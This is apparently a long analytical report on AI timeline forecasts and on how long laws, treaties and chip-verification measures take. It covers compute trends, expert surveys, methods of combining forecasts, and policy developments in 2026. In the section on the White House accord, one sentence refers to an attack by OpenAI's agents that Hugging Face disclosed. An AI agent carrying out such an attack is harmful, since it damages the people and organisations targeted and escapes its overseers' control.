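Slower growth in computing power may not slow AI by the same amount. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* points out that algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold. Even if AI investment stopped growing as a share of the economy, effective compute would rise 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. A tenfold rise has recently taken about a year, so the pace would fall by about 40%.

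That calculation treats better algorithms as independent of computing power, although researchers found many of them while their supply of chips for experiments was growing rapidly. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 post observed that the record scores that had surprised forecasters on two benchmarks came from fairly simple techniques combined with massive computation. If algorithmic gains slowed to twofold a year, a tenfold rise in effective compute would take 2.2 years. AI's contribution to research could instead speed up algorithmic gains, but METR's finding of no major bottleneck at Anthropic covers only the period to late 2027, about when the predicted slowdown would begin.

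### How a slowdown changes the forecast

If progress slows before the milestone arrives, the chance of it arriving in any given year falls. Suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 10% chance of reaching the milestone, if no earlier increase has. The table starts at the end of 2026, and the growth rate of effective compute changes from 2029.

| Time per tenfold increase after 2028 | Yearly chance after 2028 | Arrival by end of 2028 | Arrival by end of 2036 |
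|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (no slowdown) | 10% | 19% | 65% |
| 1.6 years (steady algorithmic gains, flat investment share) | 6% | 19% | 52% |
| 3 years | 3.5% | 19% | 39% |

The slowdown considerably lowers the chance of arrival by 2036 but doesn't change the chance of arrival by 2028. Limits on chips and power around 2028 are therefore a good reason to expect a long tail of late arrival dates, but they give almost no reason to doubt a forecast for 2027.

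In her 2022 forecast, Cotra gave transformative AI about a 6% chance of arriving in each of the four years after 2036, if it had not arrived by then, and about 2% in each of the ten years after 2040, if it still had not arrived. Commenters on her post thought this drop was too steep because nobody could know that growth would slow in exactly 2040, and spreading the slowdown over many possible years would make the decline gentler. Cotra agreed that her numbers might shift but defended the general pattern, arguing that a spending boom raises the yearly chance while it lasts but cannot last forever. She expected spending on training to reach tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s. The largest data centers already cost that much in 2026, although a single training run uses only part of a data center's working life. By her reasoning, both the period of high risk and the decline after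 it should come well before 2040.

Forethought reports that Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 gives the milestone a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. If the current term passes without the milestone, the chance for the next rises to 49%. If that term passes too, the chance for the one after is 35%.

A slowdown among the leading developers would not stop existing capabilities from spreading. If better algorithms and hardware together kept cutting the computing cost of reproducing a given model 4.2-fold a year, that cost would fall about 74-fold in three years. A training run that cost $1 billion in 2026 would cost about $14 million in 2029, which many more companies, governments and criminal groups could afford.

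## Expert surveys and how to combine conflicting forecasts

Forecasts based on trends, models of AI-driven research and base rates differ by decades. Another approach is to survey many informed people and combine their answers, which researchers have done for more than a decade. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

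AI Impacts, a research group, has run the longest series of surveys, polling authors of leading AI papers since 2016. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. In the 2016 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years.

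The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a smaller, more recent poll. The news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in early October 2026 whether AGI already existed, and 23 said yes.

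| Survey | Milestone | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines could take over every occupation | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens | Forecasting Research Institute |
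| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists, another 24% expect it within two years | Playtech |

All these people answered before METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, and the AI Impacts respondents answered almost two years before it. The forecasts that take the report into account come from individuals and small teams, such as Lifland and colleagues, who moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

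The panel's median of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, reaching 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

Panelists predict whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist. This gives the question a clear resolution, but readers can easily misinterpret the answers. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute corrected an earlier report that had presented one such answer as an ordinary probability. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say progress by 2030 most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. An expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

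### How wording changes the date

The same AI Impacts survey gives 2042 as the date when machines can do every task and 2098 as the date when they could take over every occupation. Jobs consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an even wider gap in the 2023 survey, with dates of 2047 and 2116. They wrote that they "do not know what accounts for this gap", as quoted by thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*. As one possible explanation, the blogger suggests that respondents expected people to keep AI out of at least one job, which would make the later date a forecast of what people will allow AI to do rather than what it will be able to do.

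Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent in December 2024 also expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. This answer is just as hard to reconcile, because it is 12 years after the date for machines that can do every task, which would include mathematics.

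To test how question framing affects answers, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave some respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave others fixed probabilities and asked for years. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts found that answers were sensitive to wording, so it kept every version in later rounds. Because the questions have stayed almost identical, the five-year shift between 2023 and 2024 is more trustworthy than the 2042 date itself.

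Analysts then have to turn the answers into one curve. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that each respondent supplies a few pairs of years and probabilities. The analyst fits a continuous distribution to each person's pairs and then combines the distributions, and both steps require judgment. If three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 60% for arrival by 2030, the mean is 25% and the median is 10%, and neither is obviously the right summary of the group's beliefs.

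The milestones also differ in how demanding they are. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, is on sale, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. A single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that date by years, even if an AI system could already break into any company's network.

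However, stricter definitions do not fully explain the differences between forecasts. The AI Impacts milestone is harder than the panel's in two respects, since it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its date is eight years earlier. Who answered and how the question was worded may matter as much as the milestone.

### Who answers

For its latest survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580. It thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

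If company researchers expect faster progress, surveys that underrepresent them will give later dates. There is some evidence that they do expect it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, which is a reason to trust them more, but they have also chosen to build this technology and earn their living from it, which could bias their forecasts.

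Other kinds of selection could make the dates too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. People who dislike the premise may not answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He objected that many assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective.

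Sandkühler and colleagues checked for nonresponse bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. They compared people by characteristics that AI Impacts could look up, so they could have missed a difference in opinion between two researchers of the same age, country and seniority.

### Forecasts that depend on policy

The AI Impacts dates assume that science continues without disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Neither forecast therefore gives the plain chance that the milestone arrives by a certain date. To get that, a forecaster has to include the policy:

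P(arrival) = P(no slowdown) × P(arrival without one) + P(slowdown) × P(arrival despite one)

Suppose AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance is 42%. A company planning its security should use the 42%. A government deciding whether to impose the slowdown should use the 50%, because otherwise it would treat its own possible action as a reason not to act.

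Policy can change forecasts of harm even more than forecasts of capability. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. They judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. When the experts assumed cost-effective safeguards, only five stayed above 10%. Those five included weapons and cyberattacks, as well as dangerous capabilities in AI systems.

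Forecasters find such conditional questions harder than ordinary ones. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters at traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. A correct answer can also mislead people about a policy's effect. Governments are most likely to pause AI development when they are already alarmed, so catastrophes might be more common in futures with a pause than without one, even if every pause reduced the danger.

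### How past forecasts turned out

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025, and his predictions for the two benchmarks in the table below were higher than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
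| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | About 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparent solution in September 2026, still without formal validation |

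Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. He found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace, and developments they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

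The panel's experts went wrong by predicting, in effect, that growth in the time horizon would almost stop. In spring 2026, the median expert expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts gave an even chance of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours at the end of 2030 would mean one doubling every 39 months. Recent doublings had taken about four months, and nothing in METR's data suggested such a slowdown.

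This record is a reason to move near-term forecasts of benchmark scores earlier, but it is weaker evidence about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 progress about equally well. Those with later timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily have been chance. People can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree on whether high scores will lead to automated research or a transformed economy.

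#### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario is unusually easy to grade because its predictions are detailed and monthly. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Todd cites a later calculation that put the pace at 70–90%. An event that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about 37 months at 65%, and 27 to 34 months at 70–90%.

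A single figure for the pace of progress relative to the scenario hides large differences between measures. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The estimated AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic is also ahead of the scenario, but Naam's figures for real research tasks are far behind it.

The title also led many readers to expect more precision than the writers intended. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, Lifland says that 2027 was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing. His median had moved later by publication, though the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years.

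The group's forecasts have changed more than the scenario's grade. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team considered one likely in 2027. Updating a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but shifts of one or two years within months suggest that further evidence could move the dates again, in either direction.

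#### Anthropic's prediction and Greenblatt's 6%

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. This AI would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on its own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt made this prediction testable. Such an AI should be able to take over virtually all AI research, most remote scientific work, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI is obviously unable to do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Greenblatt put the chance that the prediction would come true at about 6%.

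His main reason was that the prediction required much faster progress than the trends showed. He worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it. AI would have to complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months by September 2026, and automate research engineering almost entirely by December. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. The company and the mix of tasks are different, but the gap is very large.

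Greenblatt's trend was too slow. It put the 80% horizon at 3 hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview passed 3 hours seven months early. His low estimate may still prove right, because progress can be faster than the trend yet far too slow to meet Anthropic's date.

The outcome will not settle who is the better forecaster. Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving in time, and he assumes that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. Someone who had trusted both equally should trust Greenblatt about twice as much as Anthropic if it does not arrive in time, and Anthropic about eight times as much as Greenblatt if it does.

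### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In a 2026 piece published by Forethought, Toby Ord argues that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over dates instead of trying to pick the winning forecast. Many of those who disagree are intelligent, well informed and trained in different fields. Someone who holds a narrow range of dates must think these peers are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although between two equals, the other person would see it more clearly half the time.

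His second argument is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Ord points to a collection of leading estimates from 2023 in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. That year, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil also forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped heavily, and Ord suggests that one "could do a lot worse" than mixing the three. Survey forecasts are similarly broad. In 2023, AI Impacts respondents gave a 10% chance of machines that outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

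Ord's distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years, and it gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years. He published it months before METR's report. One objection is that disagreement between peers is informative when they have seen the same evidence, and experts who disagreed in the spring had not seen METR's findings about Anthropic. Their old answers may deserve little weight until they have had a chance to revise them.

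The objection is strong against the surveys, but it overstates how good the new evidence is. Anthropic's redactions leave much of it unchecked, and Mother Jones reports that one of METR's co-authors turned down a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR disclosed this and takes no money from AI companies. More importantly, OpenAI released richer data in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that had doubled at Anthropic.

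Forecasters can also update a broad distribution with new evidence. The table starts from Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. The first column shows how many times more likely METR's finding would be if transformative AI arrives in that time than if it does not. The last column assumes that OpenAI's result is half as likely if transformative AI arrives in that time as if it does not.

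| Strength of METR's finding | Chance within five years | After OpenAI's result as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 43% | 27% |
| 10 times | 71% | 56% |

After November, someone who starts with Ord's distribution should therefore shift towards earlier dates. The size of the shift depends mainly on whether Anthropic's acceleration could easily have happened even if transformative AI were still decades away. For instance, the company might have been catching up with its rivals.

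### A mixture of three forecasts

A *mixture* gives each forecast a weight and averages their probabilities for the same date:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)

The weights add up to 1 and express how much one trusts each source. The example below mixes the forecast of Lifland and colleagues, Ord's distribution and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The three forecasts are for different milestones, so the result is the chance of "something like AGI", not of a precisely defined event.

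| Forecast | Milestone | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, without a deliberate slowdown | 50% | 80% |
| Ord, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 4% | 20% |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Under 1% | 3% |

The 50% is the midpoint of the 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave, and the 80% is an assumption about how their forecast continues. The other figures come from smooth curves fitted to the percentages that Ord and the panel stated, including the panel's 20% chance of no AGI this century.

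| Weights (Lifland and colleagues / Ord / panel) | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 / 45 / 45 | 7% | 18% |
| 20 / 20 / 60 | 11% | 22% |
| 20 / 60 / 20 | 12% | 29% |
| Equal | 18% | 34% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 31% | 53% |

The combined chance by the end of 2027 is roughly half the weight given to Lifland and colleagues' forecast. The other two forecasts put almost no probability that early, so shifting weight between Ord and the panel barely changes the result. People who disagree about the next year therefore mostly disagree about how far to trust one group's reading of recent evidence, and that reading depends heavily on a single company.

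The difference between the milestones affects the combined forecast less than the choice of weights does. Suppose that the panel's demanding version of AGI arrives three years after the AI that Lifland and colleagues describe. Moving the panel's curve three years earlier to adjust for this raises its probability for the end of 2030 from 3% to 8%, but raises the equally weighted mixture only from 34% to 36%.

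The method of averaging matters more. Averaging the three median years, roughly 2028, 2038 and 2057, gives 2041, which hides a one-in-three chance of arrival by the end of 2030. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities. That gives a 24% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and only about 3% by the end of 2027, because one forecast near zero pulls the result down sharply. This makes sense when the confident forecaster knows something the others don't. Here the most confident source, the expert panel, answered months before METR's report came out, so averaging the probabilities is the better choice.

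The forecasting record supports giving Lifland and colleagues' forecasts substantial weight, since most people who expected slower progress were wrong about 2025 and 2026. But Lifland and colleagues have changed their dates repeatedly, OpenAI's data do not show the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, and people who expect AGI early have predicted benchmarks about as well as people who expect it late. Any weight between 20% and 60% seems defensible. Weights in that range imply that the chance of something like AGI is roughly 10–30% by the end of 2027 and 20–55% by the end of 2030, if nobody deliberately slows AI development.

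## How long laws, agencies and treaties take

A government cannot make much use of a forecast of AI progress until it knows how long its own measures would take. Putting a working rule in place takes four stages: officials recognise a problem, people with the power to act agree on a rule, someone assembles the staff, technical standards, inspectors and tools to enforce it, and the rule takes effect, often after a grace period.

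Lead time starts with the decision to pursue a measure, so it excludes the time officials spend recognising the problem, which can be longer than everything else. The later stages can overlap. For example, an agency can train inspectors while legislators are still debating the text.

### AI laws so far

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. ChatGPT came out 19 months into the process, and negotiators spent part of the remaining time adding rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had not covered.

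The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, will take longer still. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

US states have moved faster with narrower laws:

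| Measure | Proposed | Agreed | Takes effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | December 2023 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2023 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months and 7 years 3 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
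| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |

California's figure of one year slightly understates how long its law took, because the legislature could build on the debate over a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Both state laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which a state can demand without having inspectors. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, but its audits do not begin until 2028.

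The EU's missing standards and the late start of the Illinois audits both suggest that a lack of capacity, as well as a lack of political agreement, can delay a rule. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that building this capacity takes a long time. They warn that governments that wait until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence took far less time. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026, 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents and 17 days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord needed no vote in Congress and no new agency, but it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

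### What governments did in November 2026

The main federal bill in the United States shows that agreement can come slowly even when members of both parties want a rule. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

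*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's sponsors split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. In September, Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and said he hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December.

After the midterm elections, Trahan was reworking the bill to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate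 to override a veto by Trump if every member voted. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

The bill would take time to implement after it passed. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the version introduced in July would create a new under secretary of commerce, who could license independent organisations to assess AI companies. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, licensing took a year and the first audits took six months, the first findings would arrive at the end of 2028.

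Congress may act sooner on computer chips. The House leaders of both parties support adding export restrictions to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. A measure attached to that bill does not have to be scheduled separately.

European leaders were at an earlier stage. On 13 November, the heads of the 27 EU governments held their first summit on AI, in Dublin. Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026) reports that nobody expected a major decision from the informal meeting, although Estonia and Finland asked for a joint EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Much of the discussion concerned investment in European AI. The leaders will return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The two meetings are 12 weeks apart. On METR's fastest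 estimate, the time horizon of leading models doubles in about that time.

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a US-China dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, though the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different names for the dialogue. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

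Bessent said after the talks that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later the promise covers more weapons, but neither side has announced a way to check that the other is keeping it.

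The incident channel could start working sooner. The United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline running ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A hotline can help prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either country develops.

### Action within weeks

Governments can move quickly when an official already has the legal power to act. On Monday 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using restricted American AI chips through data centres in other countries. The rule took effect that Thursday. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States.

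Those three days cover only the final stage. Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department, and Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. Pressure on the administration grew after 29 October, when *The New York Times* reported on links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The rule took effect three weeks after that report. The department didn't need a new law because Congress had given it authority over exports years earlier.

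The rule is therefore a good template for emergency limits on chip sales but a weaker one for an order to stop training an AI model inside the United States. No federal law expressly authorizes such an order. The FRONTIER Act, which is not yet law, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Congress can also pass a new law within weeks of a disaster. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The attacks settled the argument about whether to act, and the drafters could draw on officials' earlier proposals. The act also relied on existing police and intelligence agencies, whereas an AI law passed as quickly might have few trained people to carry it out.

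### Four treaties

International agreements have taken anywhere from two years to 17:

| Agreement | Proposal or start of talks | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer | December 1986 | January 1989 | 2 years 1 month |
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 1953 | July 1957 | 3 years 8 months |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | March 1970 | 4 years 7 months |
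| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | April 1997 | 17 years 1 month |

The shorter times depend on where the count begins. Chemists published their warning about the ozone layer in 1974, and United Nations talks started in 1982, seven years before the Montreal Protocol came into force. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, almost 12 years before the treaty came into force. The table also leaves out failures, such as the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force.

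The Montreal Protocol moved quickly because a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals and could develop substitutes. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join. The first cuts were also modest, and members could tighten them later without negotiating a new treaty. AI is similar in that few companies can make the most advanced chips. But substitutes let people keep their refrigerators without the chemicals, while a country that gives up more capable AI has no substitute for the military and commercial advantages it expects.

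The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons while keeping their own. It is a reasonable comparison for an agreement to stop dangerous AI from spreading, but a poor one for a halt to frontier development, which would restrict the two leading countries themselves. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons when the treaty opened for signature, did not join until 1992.

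**The IAEA** helped countries with civil nuclear power and inspected their facilities to check that they were not diverting material to weapons. Its history shows that much work can remain after an agreement enters into force. The agency adopted its first inspection system in 1961, more than three years after its founding. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq that inspections under the existing rules had missed, and the agency did not approve stronger rules until 1997.

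**The Chemical Weapons Convention** is the closest match for inspecting AI companies, because its inspectors must look for weapons work in ordinary chemical plants without exposing trade secrets. However, Cold War distrust slowed the negotiations for most of the 1980s, and 65 countries then had to ratify the finished text before it took effect. An AI agreement between two governments could avoid the second delay, so the convention's 17 years is probably too pessimistic an estimate.

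In the United States, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security consultancy Gladstone AI, told the podcaster Liron Shapira that he considers a US–China treaty a non-starter for that reason. A president can make a political agreement without the Senate, but a successor can abandon it just as easily. The Iran nuclear deal, one such agreement, took effect six months after it was concluded in July 2015, helped by IAEA inspectors who already knew the country. Trump withdrew from it in 2018.

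### Can anyone check compliance?

An agreement to limit AI training would require each country to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has, where they are and what they are used for. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, without learning how to copy the model. Harris told Shapira that no existing technology could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

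Methods for checking where chips are located are closer to ready than methods for checking what they are used for. According to Lau and colleagues, Nvidia's new compliance measures require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. Location checks can help uncover smuggling, but a chip in the right building could still be used to train a forbidden model. To detect that, inspectors would need trustworthy records of each chip's activity, or devices that measure it from outside.

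If only new chips had built-in monitoring, much of the world's AI computing power would go unmonitored at first. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and every chip made from the start of 2027 has a monitoring device. By the end of 2029, the stock would be eight times as large as at the end of 2026, and seven-eighths of it would be monitored. The remaining eighth would be all the chips that existed at the end of 2026, except those that had worn out. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, those old chips could also do training work that would have needed 27 times as much computing power in 2026. A reliable system would therefore also need inspections of existing data centres or devices that inspectors could add to old chips.

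Politics could delay verification even if engineers solved these problems. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump after the September summit: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Inspections would require both countries to open up, including the one that believes it is ahead.

Nobody has a firm estimate of how long the verification technology would take to develop. The IAEA's first inspection system took over three years from the agency's founding, so three years is a plausible working figure for AI, though the actual time could be shorter or longer. Governments can do much of this work before they reach an agreement. If negotiations take four years and verification takes three, starting both at the same time would make an agreement ready after four years instead of seven.

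### Comparing lead times with forecasts

Let T be the time until a dangerous milestone arrives and L the lead time of a measure. The chance that the measure is ready first is

P(T > L) = 1 − P(T ≤ L)

The table applies this to three measures that governments begin at the end of 2026. The near-2027 column uses Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The next column uses Ord's distribution for transformative AI, and the last weights the two equally.

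| Measure | Ready by | Near-2027 forecast | Ord's forecast | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month order | Mid-2027 | 85% | 98% | 92% |
| Two-year law | End of 2028 | 37% | 90% | 64% |
| Seven-year treaty | End of 2033 | 8% | 65% | 37% |

The near-2027 column uses the same figures as the earlier mixture of forecasts: a 50% chance of arrival before 2028, which is the midpoint of the forecasters' 35–65% range, and an assumed 80% chance by the end of 2030. It also uses a constant yearly risk from 2028 onwards. The 85% is based on an assumed 15% chance of arrival by mid-2027, because most of the forecasters' methods put even the superhuman AI researcher, an earlier milestone, in July 2027 or later.

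Using the ends of the 35–65% range instead of its midpoint gives the two-year law a 26–48% chance of being ready in time and the seven-year treaty a 6–10% chance. The treaty would probably come too late anywhere in that range. The two forecasts differ most on the treaty and the law, and hardly at all on the six-month order. Under either forecast, the order would probably be ready in time if the government has the legal power to issue it.

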